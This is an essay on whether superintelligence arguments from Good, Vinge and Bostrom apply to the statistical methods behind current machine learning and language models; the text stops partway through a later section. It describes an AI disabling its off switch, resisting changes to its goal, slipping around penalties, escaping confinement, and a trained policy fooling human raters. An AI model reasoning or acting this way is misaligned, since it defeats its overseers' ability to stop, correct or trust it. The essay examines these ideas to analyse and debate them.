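# Whether arguments about superintelligence bear on the statistical methods of current AI

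## Superintelligence arguments and the statistics behind current AI

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive fields. Mathematicians and philosophers have written about the idea since the 1960s, and several of them concluded that building one would carry existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They worked out most of their reasoning before any of today's AI products existed. Those products come from machine learning, in which engineers fit a statistical model to data instead of writing rules by hand. The best known are large language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Researchers disagree about whether much of that earlier reasoning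 applies to these systems.

### From Good to Bostrom

Good (1965), a statistician, gave the earliest full statement of the superintelligence argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

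Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but added that the value could be negative because the human race might become redundant.

Good's guesses about how a superintelligent machine would work matter more here than his guess that one would more likely than not be built before 2000. He expected a vast artificial neural network that would handle ordinary language with ease and learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Connections between neurons would strengthen when they contributed to a success and weaken with disuse. He treated memory as a problem of statistical retrieval, and he measured the information in a statement as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that someone assigns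 to the statement beforehand. Some details have aged badly, such as his suggestion that tiny radio transmitters might link the neurons. But the founding text of this literature describes a network that learns from reward and works in probabilities, so it is hard to argue that the idea of superintelligence was unrelated to statistics from the start.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, turned Good's scenario into a warning. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because existing models of human affairs would then stop working. He thought Good had missed the worst consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge thought that physical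 confinement would fail, because a mind running a million times faster than its guards would eventually talk its way out, and that strict built-in rules would make a machine less able than its unrestricted competitors. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes.

Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware and said almost nothing about the software. He joked that researchers, taken by surprise, would protest that they "were just tweaking some parameters". That phrase fairly describes how current AI is trained, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

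The book that brought the subject into universities and technology companies was by a philosopher. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, kept Good's intelligence explosion and dropped Vinge's "singularity", a word that he thought had picked up an "almost millenarian" aura. He also declined to rely on extrapolated growth curves. In place of Good's one-line inference he offered a rough equation, which Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, set out in a review of the book. The speed at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort that goes into improving it (Bostrom's "optimization power") divided by how hard further improvement is ("recalcitrance"):

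d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

While human developers do the work, *O* depends on them. Past a crossover point, the system does most of the work itself, so *O* grows with *I*. If *R* then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows at a constant rate, and if *R* rises faster than that, growth slows. Good's inference from "could design a better machine" to an explosion therefore needs a premise about difficulty that he never supplied.

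Brundage collected doubts on this point. The economist Robin Hanson held that intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it, and no one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending on a technology strongly affects how fast it progresses. Yoshua Bengio, one of the developers of modern neural networks, suspected that AI might be limited by the same growing complexity that limits human brains, but admitted that nobody could offer more than informed guesses. Brundage concluded that Bostrom had shown the possibility to be worth studying but had not settled the question.

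Bostrom knew perfectly well that neural networks were statistical models. His first chapter describes many of them as performing maximum likelihood estimation, the standard statistical procedure of choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. What he added was an ideal to measure such methods against. His perfect Bayesian agent starts with a probability for every way the world could be, with simpler worlds more probable, and strikes out the worlds that each new observation excludes. It also has a utility function *U*, which assigns every possible world *w* a number for how desirable it is. For each available action *a* it computes

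EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*w* | *a*) × *U*(*w*)

and takes the action with the highest total. No physical computer could do this. Bostrom's illustration is a lone monitor of a million pixels, each permanently on or off, which already has more possible states than all the computations ever likely to take place in the observable universe. He therefore described AI research as a search for workable shortcuts to the ideal.

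*Review of Superintelligence* (2016) objects that Bostrom applies a precise idea, the "Bayesian rational agent", in general terms, which makes a vague argument seem technically validated. The objection is unfair to Bostrom's first chapter, where the definition is exact, but it has more force against the step from the ideal agent to real machines. The agent in the equation has a rule for learning and a rule for choosing, and the rule for choosing needs a utility function, *U*. A system could approximate the learning rule very well without containing anything that corresponds to *U*.

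Critics of the whole tradition often call the event it anticipates an eschaton, from the Greek for "last thing". In religious doctrine, the eschaton is the final event of history, and eschatology is the set of beliefs about it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* uses the phrase "AGI eschaton" for a story in which a godlike machine arrives in 2027, believers upload their minds, and everyone else is left behind. The political theorist Schwarz (2025), in *Conjuring the End*, connects talk of doom and rebirth among technology leaders with their growing and more visible power. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* criticizes the belief that the future will inevitably be digital rather than biological.

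These writers choose the word to suggest that the expectation of superintelligence is a prophecy, held on faith and useful to the people who preach it. Vinge's talk of "benevolent gods" and Good's "deus ex machina" gave them material. But the accusation is about how people hold the belief, and a forecast that resembles a prophecy can still be right or wrong on its evidence. Part of that evidence is technical, starting with how developers build the machines.

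### How developers build a current system

Yoshua Bengio, who doubted an intelligence explosion in 2015, chaired the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to write. The report divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text and other data. They then put a neural network through pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A neural network is a stack of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out useless, and training consists of changing them.

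For a language model the task is to predict the next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Suppose the training text runs "She poured the tea into the" and the next word is "cup". To keep the sums small, suppose also that the network knows only three candidates. It gives each candidate a score *z*, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ)

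Say that the result is 0.7 for "cup", 0.2 for "pot" and 0.1 for "sink". The loss function, the number that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct word:

*L* = −ln 0.7 = 0.36

Had the network been certain of "cup", the loss would have been zero. The next job is to find how the loss would change if each score rose slightly. That list of slopes is the gradient, and for this loss it has a very simple form, the probability minus 1 for the correct word and the probability minus 0 for the others:

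(0.7 − 1, 0.2 − 0, 0.1 − 0) = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1)

A negative slope means that raising the score lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves each score in the direction opposite its slope, so "cup" goes up and the other two go down. If the scores moved by the full amounts (0.3 up, 0.2 down, 0.1 down), the new probabilities would be 0.788, 0.137 and 0.075, and the loss would fall to 0.24. The correction is larger when the word that actually appears had a lower probability. If the author had written "sink", the loss would have been 2.30 and the gradient (0.7, 0.2, −0.9).

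In a real network, the scores depend on the weights, so training adjusts the weights rather than the scores themselves. The training program uses the chain rule of calculus to carry the gradient backwards through the layers, which gives a slope for every weight. It averages the slopes over a large batch of text, changes each weight by a tiny amount, and repeats the process with the next batch.

The probability that a model gives to a whole passage is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Minimising the total loss is therefore the same as making the training text as probable as possible. This is the maximum likelihood estimation that Bostrom described, so the training is statistics in the strict sense. The loss also matches Good's measure of information except for the base of the logarithm, so 0.36 in natural units is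 0.51 in his. The loss measures how well the model predicts the text, and its formula has no term for how desirable any state of the world is.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers change this in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model with the same loss on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers, or a large collection of radiological images for a model that will work in radiology.

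The procedure changes more when developers use reinforcement learning, which makes a system's outputs more likely when they earn a higher score, called the reward. The model produces an answer, something scores it, and the training program adjusts the weights in proportion to the score, with no correct next word to compare against. Using the same three words, suppose the model chooses at random according to its probabilities, produces "pot" and receives a reward of 1. In the simplest version of the method, the gradient is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), the same as if "pot" had been the correct next word. With a reward of −1, every sign flips and "pot" becomes less likely. In practice, the score usually applies to a whole answer of hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the training program uses that score for every token in the answer.

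The reward can come from people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. A common formula makes the probability of preferring answer A to answer B equal to 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is A's reward minus B's. If *d* is 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person will read. But it is also a fitted model, and its errors can give an answer a higher score than it deserves.

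In mathematics and programming, rewards can come from a more direct source. Developers set problems whose answers a program can check, for instance by comparing a final number or running code against tests. Bengio and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It underlies much of the progress in "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without intermediate steps answers "a sugar cube" and defends that answer. A reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares each with the clues, and settles on the beans.

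These later stages matter to the dispute because they weaken the popular description of a model as something that "only predicts the next word". Pre-training fits a model to text that people wrote, but reinforcement learning favours whatever output scores well, including output that no person would have written. The description therefore fits the form of the model's output better than it fits what shaped the model. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. However, the reward is part of the training program. The finished model does not receive it and need not represent it, so reinforcement learning alone does not show that a model has acquired something like Bostrom's *U*.

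The last step is to connect the model to other software. A model by itself only turns text into more text. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of actions toward a task. It works in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or an instruction to run a file; a surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the text; and the model continues from there until the task is done or the program stops it. Bengio and colleagues call the surrounding software "scaffolding" and write that it allows models to "plan ahead, pursue goals, and interact with the world". An engineer can read "pursue goals" as shorthand for completing assigned tasks, but one of the main disputes is whether a stronger reading is ever justified.

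### Machine learning without a language model

Much of the AI that affects people's lives has no such loop and does not generate text. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists typical outputs of automated decision systems: a refused credit card, an X-ray finding that a patient's bones have stopped growing, a denial of bail, a donor organ offered to someone else. Bostrom's 2014 survey likewise included hearing aids that filter out noise, systems that recommend books, software that helps doctors diagnose breast cancer, and a US State Department face recognition system with over 75 million photographs for visa processing.

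Much of the same mathematics applies to a simple credit scorer, but little else does. The scorer takes a few dozen facts about an applicant, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability of default. Past loans supply the correct answers, and the loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If it put the chance of repayment at 0.7 and the borrower repaid, the loss is 0.36, as in the teacup example. But the scorer outputs only one number per applicant. It has no tools, takes no sequence of actions, and would not gain these abilities by running for ten years.

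A credit-scoring system can still do serious damage. It may penalise people for a characteristic that has nothing to do with whether they repay, and those refused a loan often cannot find out why. Müller points out that with machine learning even an expert may not know which pattern the system found. Credit scorers built on neural networks share this opacity with the largest language models, but they lack the capacity to act over many steps, on which arguments about superintelligence depend. A claim about "current AI" can therefore be true of an agent that writes and runs its own code but false of an image classifier, even though both were trained by gradient descent.

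### Three senses of "bear on"

People who ask whether arguments about superintelligence bear on the statistical methods of current AI may be asking any of three questions, and much of the disagreement comes from answering one with evidence about another.

Arguments about superintelligence rest on premises that may or may not be true of trained systems. I. J. Good's premise was that machines would take over the design of machines. Bostrom added the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Testing these premises requires studying what training produces, how agents behave when a task conflicts with a restriction, and how quickly further improvement gets harder. Credit-scoring models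 are not evidence against the premises, because nobody claimed that the premises applied to them.

The question may also be whether arguments about superintelligence have led anyone to useful methods and tests. This is partly a historical question about who devised a technique, why, and whether others would have devised it anyway (RLHF is a contested case). The arguments can lead to useful work even if their premises are false. Someone with a mistaken theory of why machines will resist shutdown may still design a good test of whether a particular agent ignores a stop command, and the test will be just as useful to a colleague who rejects the theory.

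The third possibility is that attention to superintelligence may change what governments, companies and journalists do about AI already in use. It could draw money and scrutiny away from systems used to refuse loans and bail, or it could build up testing bodies and legal powers that are then applied to those systems too. Experiments on neural networks cannot show which way the effect goes, but budgets, laws, news coverage and surveys can provide evidence.

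A person can answer the three questions differently without contradiction. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Newport rejects the premises because he thinks that nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligent machine and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. Yet he also thinks the laboratories' obsession with building one does real harm. An engineer, by contrast, might accept every premise and find that a theory of ideal agents gives no help with the network she is building. Brundage took the premises of Bostrom's book seriously and also thought it held useful lessons for designing less powerful systems, even if superintelligence never came. He added that AI already touched billions of lives every day, which might make it important to govern it more democratically whether or not superintelligence arrived.

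## The view that large models are statistical and social tools

Newport objects that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) have a more basic objection: they think that people who debate when large models will turn into superintelligent agents have misunderstood what a large model is. They make this argument in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. Its authors are the political scientist Henry Farrell, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. Farrell and Shalizi took the argument further in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they call it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. A category error is a mistake about what kind of thing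 something is, such as treating a library as if it had desires.

### Libraries, markets and models

Writing, print, libraries and internet search are cultural technologies because they give people access to what others have worked out. Farrell and colleagues class large models as cultural technologies too. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's outputs during training.

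Unlike a library, a model can change the form of what it stores, for example by condensing ornate prose into plain language or recasting a simple argument in metaphors. So the article also compares models to markets, bureaucracies and elections, which rework information as well as passing it on. When the price of flour rises, a baker doesn't need to know whether the cause was a drought or a rail strike, because the price already combines what thousands of farmers, millers and hauliers know. Gross domestic product similarly summarizes a national economy. People often talk about "the market" as if it were a person, and Farrell and colleagues think that chatbots invite the same mistake, because people have always used invented characters to make sense of things too large to picture.

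In their account, an intelligent agent perceives a changing world and acts on it, builds new models of that world, revises them as evidence comes in, and designs new goals. They hold that large models lack these capacities and that making the models bigger will not supply them. But they accept that an artificial system could have them one day, since human brains do. If large models only lack certain capacities, researchers can test for them, which they could not do if a large model were the wrong kind of thing to be intelligent, as a library is. The answer may differ between a model from 2023 and one that developers have since trained on rewards and connected to tools.

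### What compression leaves out

Farrell and colleagues describe large models as "lossy JPEGs" of their training data. JPEG is an image format that shrinks photographs by dropping fine detail, and it is called lossy because the original cannot be recovered from the result.

Farrell and Shalizi illustrate the idea with the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago. Dealers sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that distant buyers could purchase it without inspecting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the better grade required 58 pounds to the bushel, and one farmer delivered wheat at 62 pounds and another at 55. The owner of the grain elevator would pay the first farmer for the better grade and the second for the worse one, then mix equal amounts to get 58.5 pounds to the bushel and sell it all as the better grade. Because the first farmer was paid nothing extra for exceeding the standard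 by four pounds, the elevator owner kept the value of the difference. Honest traders also gained from the grades. But many farmers felt robbed and had trouble explaining how, since the rules looked purely technical.

In a language model, the detail goes missing during training. Training lowers the average loss over all the text, so it can sacrifice rare cases for common ones. Suppose that a change to the weights lowers the loss by 0.02 on the 99% of passages that are of a common kind and raises it by 1 on the other 1%. The average loss then falls by

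0.99 × 0.02 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.0098

and the change counts as an improvement. In the rare passages, however, the model now gives the correct word little more than a third of the probability it gave before. A very large network can learn a great many rare patterns as well, so the trade is often gentler than this. Farrell and Shalizi's point is that every statistical model makes some trade of this kind, and that the model may give no sign when it has reached a case it handles badly.

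The comparison therefore raises the questions of whose cases are rare and who benefits from the missing detail. If a government uses a language model to summarise public comments on a proposed rule, the summary will probably get the common complaints right. It is more likely to omit the one letter that identifies a problem no one else noticed, and such letters are a large part of the reason for inviting comments. A human official can rethink a policy in response to an unusual case, while a classifier applies the boundary it has already learned.

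People also adapt to whatever measure their superiors rely on. Chinese leaders have promoted provincial officials partly on economic growth figures, and officials have responded by doctoring the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect the same contest if leaders turn to reports generated by language models, with officials planting documents for the model to summarise. Nobody can predict whether leaders or officials would gain. None of these problems requires a machine with its own aims, and a theory of superintelligent agents does little to help with them.

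Large models may be hard to control even if they are social tools. *Understanding AI as a social technology*, a newsletter essay by Farrell, offers the social account as an alternative both to forecasts of runaway superintelligence and to the view of AI as "normal technology". Farrell quotes a 2010 piece in which Shalizi wrote that the Singularity had already happened, in the industrial revolution. Shalizi saw in markets and bureaucracies "an implacable drive" to expand, although he thought words like "purpose" too human for them. This supports Bostrom's side more than it may seem to. If a system with no intentions can keep growing and can crush people who depend on it, then proving that a large model is not an agent does not prove that people will stay in control of it. The social account rejects only one mechanism, in which a machine plans how to reach a goal of its own.

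### Goals, trade-offs and Lawrence's objection

Farrell and Shalizi doubt that anyone could write a utility function, like that of Bostrom's ideal agent, for a large organisation. Their example, from the political scientist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, is the Work Projects Administration, an American employment agency of the 1930s. It had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help, and no calculation can determine how much of one goal is worth giving up for the other. Officials at every level settle such conflicts by bargaining and adjustment, so a machine that optimises a number cannot simply replace them.

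Farrell and Shalizi add that language models "are not, in fact, optimizers", because the optimiser is part of the training program. They also cite 2026 research by Hägele and colleagues in which models became less coherent the longer they reasoned. They are right about optimisers, though the point is limited. Their point about trade-offs is a weaker objection to Bostrom's argument, which does not require the utility function to be a good one. If no single number captures what people value, a machine that pursued one anyway would be more dangerous.

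Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, had raised similar doubts in a 2016 review of Bostrom's book. He first objected that Bostrom never defines intelligence and so can use whichever aspect of it suits a given scenario. Lawrence's working definition was the use of information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task.

He then questioned whether a machine could beat humans at everything, as the definition of superintelligence requires. He roughly estimated that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second but can communicate only about 100 bits a second, a ratio of 10¹³, compared with about 10 for an ordinary computer. People therefore think far more than they can share, and they spend much of that thinking guessing what others are thinking. If human emotional intelligence grew out of this limit on communication, a machine without that limit might be unable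 to match it. The psychologist Steven Pinker has likewise objected to placing all minds on a single scale of intelligence. But a machine could be dangerous without beating humans at everything, so this objection weakens the definition of superintelligence more than the warning about it.

Lawrence's more fundamental argument concerns uncertainty. Errors in a forecast accumulate, and past some horizon extra computing power hardly helps. Bostrom had imagined a machine told to make a million paperclips that never stops, because it can never be completely certain that it has made enough. Lawrence replied that an intelligent system responds to doubt by holding back, since acting uses energy and the benefit is tiny. That is true if the system values saving energy. Lawrence's definition of intelligence guarantees that it does, but a utility function that counted only paperclips would not. He and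 Bostrom disagree about whether good sense is part of intelligence, and calculations about forecast errors can't settle that. Lawrence also accepted that the limit of machine intelligence is probably far above human ability.

His argument about training was stronger. The objective functions that he and his colleagues wrote were formulas for narrow tasks such as classification, and he thought they corresponded poorly to the "final goal" of an intelligent system. Today's models do far more than the classifiers of 2016, but developers still cannot determine a model's goals from its objective function.

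### Passing knowledge on and finding it out

Gopnik's part of the argument concerns where knowledge comes from. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguish transmission from discovery. In transmission, people copy ideas faithfully from one another, whether or not the ideas are true. Young children, for example, will copy every step of an adult's procedure, including steps that plainly contribute nothing. In discovery, people infer the structure of the world from evidence, and new evidence can overturn their conclusions. A culture needs both, because without discovery people would eventually have nothing worth copying.

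Pre-training rewards a language model for matching text, and the loss does not measure whether that text is true. Yiu and colleagues therefore expected models to be good at passing on existing knowledge and extending it modestly. For example, anyone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder reaches a higher one. Recognizing that a teapot can replace a pair of compasses requires more than this kind of extension.

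Their experiment used cases of that kind. In one problem, participants had to draw a circle without compasses. They could choose a ruler, which people associate with compasses but which doesn't help; a teapot, whose round base they could trace; or a stove. For comparison, the experimenters also asked which object "would go best" with the usual tool, which participants could answer by association alone. The experimenters tested 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. They also gave the same problems in writing to five language models, repeating each problem six times to cover every order of the three options.

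| | Matched the associated object to the usual tool | Chose the object that would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The last figure, for text-davinci-003, is far below the 33% or so that random choice among three objects would score, so the model was not guessing. Association must have led it to a wrong object nearly every time, as the theory predicts. The evidence from GPT-4 is much weaker. It trailed the children by 9.3 percentage points, but the standard errors of the two averages combine to about 5.3 points, so the gap could be due to chance. It trailed the adults by nearly 20 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. The children had also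 watched animations while the models received only text, although Yiu and colleagues report from ongoing work that children can do the task with text alone.

A second line of research used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when someone puts the right object or combination of objects on it. Four-year-olds who were free to experiment worked out how the machine behaved, but language models given a written record of the children's experiments did not. Some of the models cited the team's published articles in their answers, which shows how hard it is to keep a well-known test out of the training data.

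### The same questions with newer models

All those models are now old. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, returned to the detector with Gopnik among the authors, and this time they let the models run their own tests. Four objects lay beside a machine, and some of them were "nexioms", a word coined to avoid the published literature. Either any nexiom would switch the machine on, or all of them had to be present together. With 16 possible sets of nexioms and two rules, there were 32 hypotheses to begin with. The researchers measured the information from each test as

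log₂(*N* before / *N* after)

where *N* is the number of hypotheses still consistent with the evidence. A test that cuts 32 hypotheses to 16 yields one bit.

When one nexiom was enough, GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in all 24 trials, and 48 of 51 adults did so. On the harder rule, which needed all the nexioms together, GPT-5 succeeded in 22 of 24 trials (92%), compared with 34 of 51 adults (67%). In the successful cases, GPT-5 used slightly fewer tests on average than the adults (10.4 against 11.2). The other five models did worse on the harder rule, and DeepSeek's chat model succeeded in only one of 24 trials.

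Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally fell short of the "top" human participants, but they define that group as those who answered perfectly, so no model could have scored higher. The 24 trials were six arrangements repeated four times each, so they provide less evidence than 24 separate problems would, and a world of four objects and two rules is far simpler than a laboratory. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a language model cannot discover something new by experiment.

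Models still have more difficulty with tools. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) generated 14,000 problems that require repurposing an object, such as using a key's rigid, sharp tip to open a sealed box, and tested ten models. The models often picked a plausible object, but performance dropped by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part and the physical property that made it work. Models in the GPT-5 family, which are strong at logical reasoning, did worse at finding novel uses than Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. An automated process wrote the answer key, so some answers marked wrong may be workable solutions that the key did not list. Still, the results are close to what Yiu and colleagues predicted in 2023, and increasing the size of the models soon stopped helping.

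### Replies from training, tools and mathematics

How developers trained a model does not settle what it can do. A network that has to predict the next line in a long record of detector experiments could memorise common phrases, but it would predict better if it kept track internally of which objects set off the detector. A loss function that measures only text can therefore favour an internal model of what the text is about. Yiu and colleagues largely accept this. They present their tests as a way to find out which abilities text alone can produce, and they say they were not looking for a single decisive failure.

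Reinforcement learning makes the imitation account harder to defend. Farrell and colleagues treat human feedback as one more way of putting human judgement into a model. That is fair when the reward comes from people's ratings, but less convincing when it comes from running a program against tests, because that training favours code that works, including code nobody has written before. Yiu and colleagues had already acknowledged that some reinforcement learning systems come closer to truth-seeking than language models do, though the two algorithms they tried on the detector did poorly. By their own standard, a language model trained on checkable rewards has had some contact with a fact outside its text. The contact is narrow, since the reward depends only on whether the code passes the tests, not on whether the tests are good.

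The use of models as agents adds a further difficulty. Samiei and colleagues also studied people who proposed their own tests but saw the results of somebody else's. Under the harder rule, only 12% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who saw the results of their own tests. Discovery seems to depend on choosing an action and then seeing what it did, which an agent can do and a library catalogue cannot. However, developers retrain the largest models only at long intervals, so what an agent finds out during a task usually stays in its working text and leaves the weights unchanged, whereas a child who has understood the detector keeps the knowledge.

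New mathematics would be the clearest counterexample to the claim that models only pass on what people know, because a proof of an open problem cannot be in the training data. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, discusses recent "AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics" on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*. She argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. The episode also covers Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unintended cues from its questioners.

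How much a mathematical result of this kind proves depends on whether the proof is correct and how much people contributed to it. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and people then need only confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Specialists have to check a proof in ordinary prose. An announcement by the company that built the model can't replace either check. The label "AI-assisted" doesn't show how much people contributed, because it covers everything from a literature search to a complete argument. A correct proof with little human guidance would refute the strong claim in Yiu and colleagues' conclusion that language models "are not innovators themselves". It would count less against the *Science* article, which already predicts that large models will reveal patterns in human knowledge that no individual could see.

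In an interview recorded in October 2025, Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, Gopnik still argued that AI is a cultural technology rather than an intelligence. Farrell and Shalizi set aside scientific uses, such as predicting how proteins fold, to concentrate on language models and institutions. They could answer the mathematical results by pointing out that mathematics is unusual, because a checker can reject a false proof at once and so supplies the test against reality that text lacks. That answer would preserve the distinction between transmission and discovery, but it would also place a model that works with a proof checker, or was trained with one, partly on the side of discovery.

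## The view that the arguments apply to any capable optimiser

Defenders of the older arguments think the danger depends on how well a system can bring about outcomes and which outcomes it favours, so it matters little to them whether a language model imitates people or discovers things for itself. They use "optimiser" to mean anything that compares possible actions and takes the one that scores best by some standard. Engineers could write an optimiser by hand or train one on data, and these defenders think a sufficiently capable one would be dangerous for the same reasons either way.

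### The argument in six premises

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version in 2008, arguing that systems with almost any goal would tend towards the same "drives", such as protecting themselves and gathering resources. Bostrom combined that idea with the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper and again in *Superintelligence*. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Intelligence is skill at finding means to an end.
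2. Almost any amount of that skill can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. People will build a system that has far more of the skill than they do and that chooses its actions to advance some final goal.
4. For almost any final goal, the system is more likely to succeed if it has more resources, keeps running and keeps its goal unchanged (instrumental convergence).
5. Unless the goal gives enough weight to what people need, the system has no reason to leave them the resources and control they depend on.
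6. The system's greater skill lets it get its way when people resist.

If all six hold, people lose control of their future, whatever the system is made of.

The arguments start from a definition of intelligence that is narrower than the everyday one. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, a Notes from the Circus blog essay critical of the whole tradition, reports that Bostrom's 2012 paper roughly equated intelligence with the capacity for instrumental reasoning. Lawrence's reply to the paperclip story, that an intelligent machine would know when to stop, used a different definition that included good sense.

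A chess program illustrates orthogonality. It searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the score, the same search, with the same knowledge of chess, will look for the surest way to lose. In Bostrom's formula for expected utility, the probabilities and utilities are likewise separate factors, so either can change without the other. Some philosophers object that a clever enough being would work out what is right and then want to do it. The usual reply is that a person can understand exactly what a moral code requires and not care. Even if the reply succeeds, orthogonality is only a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not about which goals developers are likely to produce.

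For instrumental convergence, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Take an office robot whose only goal is to deliver one cup of coffee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 98% chance of succeeding if nobody interferes, and that there is a 10% chance of somebody switching it off on the way. If it sets out at once, the probability of success is

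0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882

The robot could also disable its off switch first. That would take time and lower the chance of success to 97%, but nobody could then interrupt it. Since 0.97 is more than 0.882, a robot that maximises the chance of coffee disables the switch. The calculation includes no fear or wish to live. The same reasoning favours getting money for the coffee, getting a key to the kitchen, and stopping anyone from changing the goal to tea. The robot would resist that change because it judges the change by its present goal, and a robot that fetched tea would deliver no coffee.

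Engineers could subtract 0.2 from the robot's score for disabling the switch. That plan would then score 0.77, and the robot would leave the switch alone. But it might instead take a back staircase where nobody could reach it in time. Ngo and colleagues use Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "nearest unblocked strategy" for this problem, in which a system that optimises hard for a goal exploits small gaps in the rules meant to restrain it.

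The example is also partly reassuring, because survival is useful to the robot only until it has delivered the coffee. Ngo and colleagues therefore worry mainly about "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long periods, on large scales or in unfamiliar situations. A robot that had to supply the office with coffee for ever might have a reason to acquire a plantation. Popular versions of the argument often omit this qualification. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*, for instance, says that a superintelligence "will seek more resources" whatever its goal. Bostrom's thesis gives a system a reason to do so, but that reason can be too weak to matter if the goal is small or if acquiring resources takes too much effort or risk.

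None of the six premises refers to neural networks. But the premise that the system will have a final goal was easier to accept when writers could imagine a programmer typing it in. Programmers don't write a final goal into a language model, and neither the loss nor the reward used in training becomes part of the finished model. Anyone who applies the argument to a language model therefore has to explain how it would acquire a final goal.

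### How training might supply a goal

Ngo and colleagues try to give that explanation. They point out that most earlier writers described the danger in abstract terms, often taken from classical AI, and that the few who discussed deep learning did so informally. They instead assume that developers pre-train one large network, fine-tune it with RLHF on a wide range of computer tasks and then deploy it, and that the result is far more capable than present systems. They call the trained network a policy, the standard term for a rule that selects actions.

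They begin with errors in the reward. In an experiment they cite, people rated a policy that was supposed to grasp a ball with a claw. It learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, where it looked as though it was grasping the ball, and the raters rewarded it because they could see only the appearance. This step depends on the fact that the reward in RLHF follows human judgement, including its mistakes.

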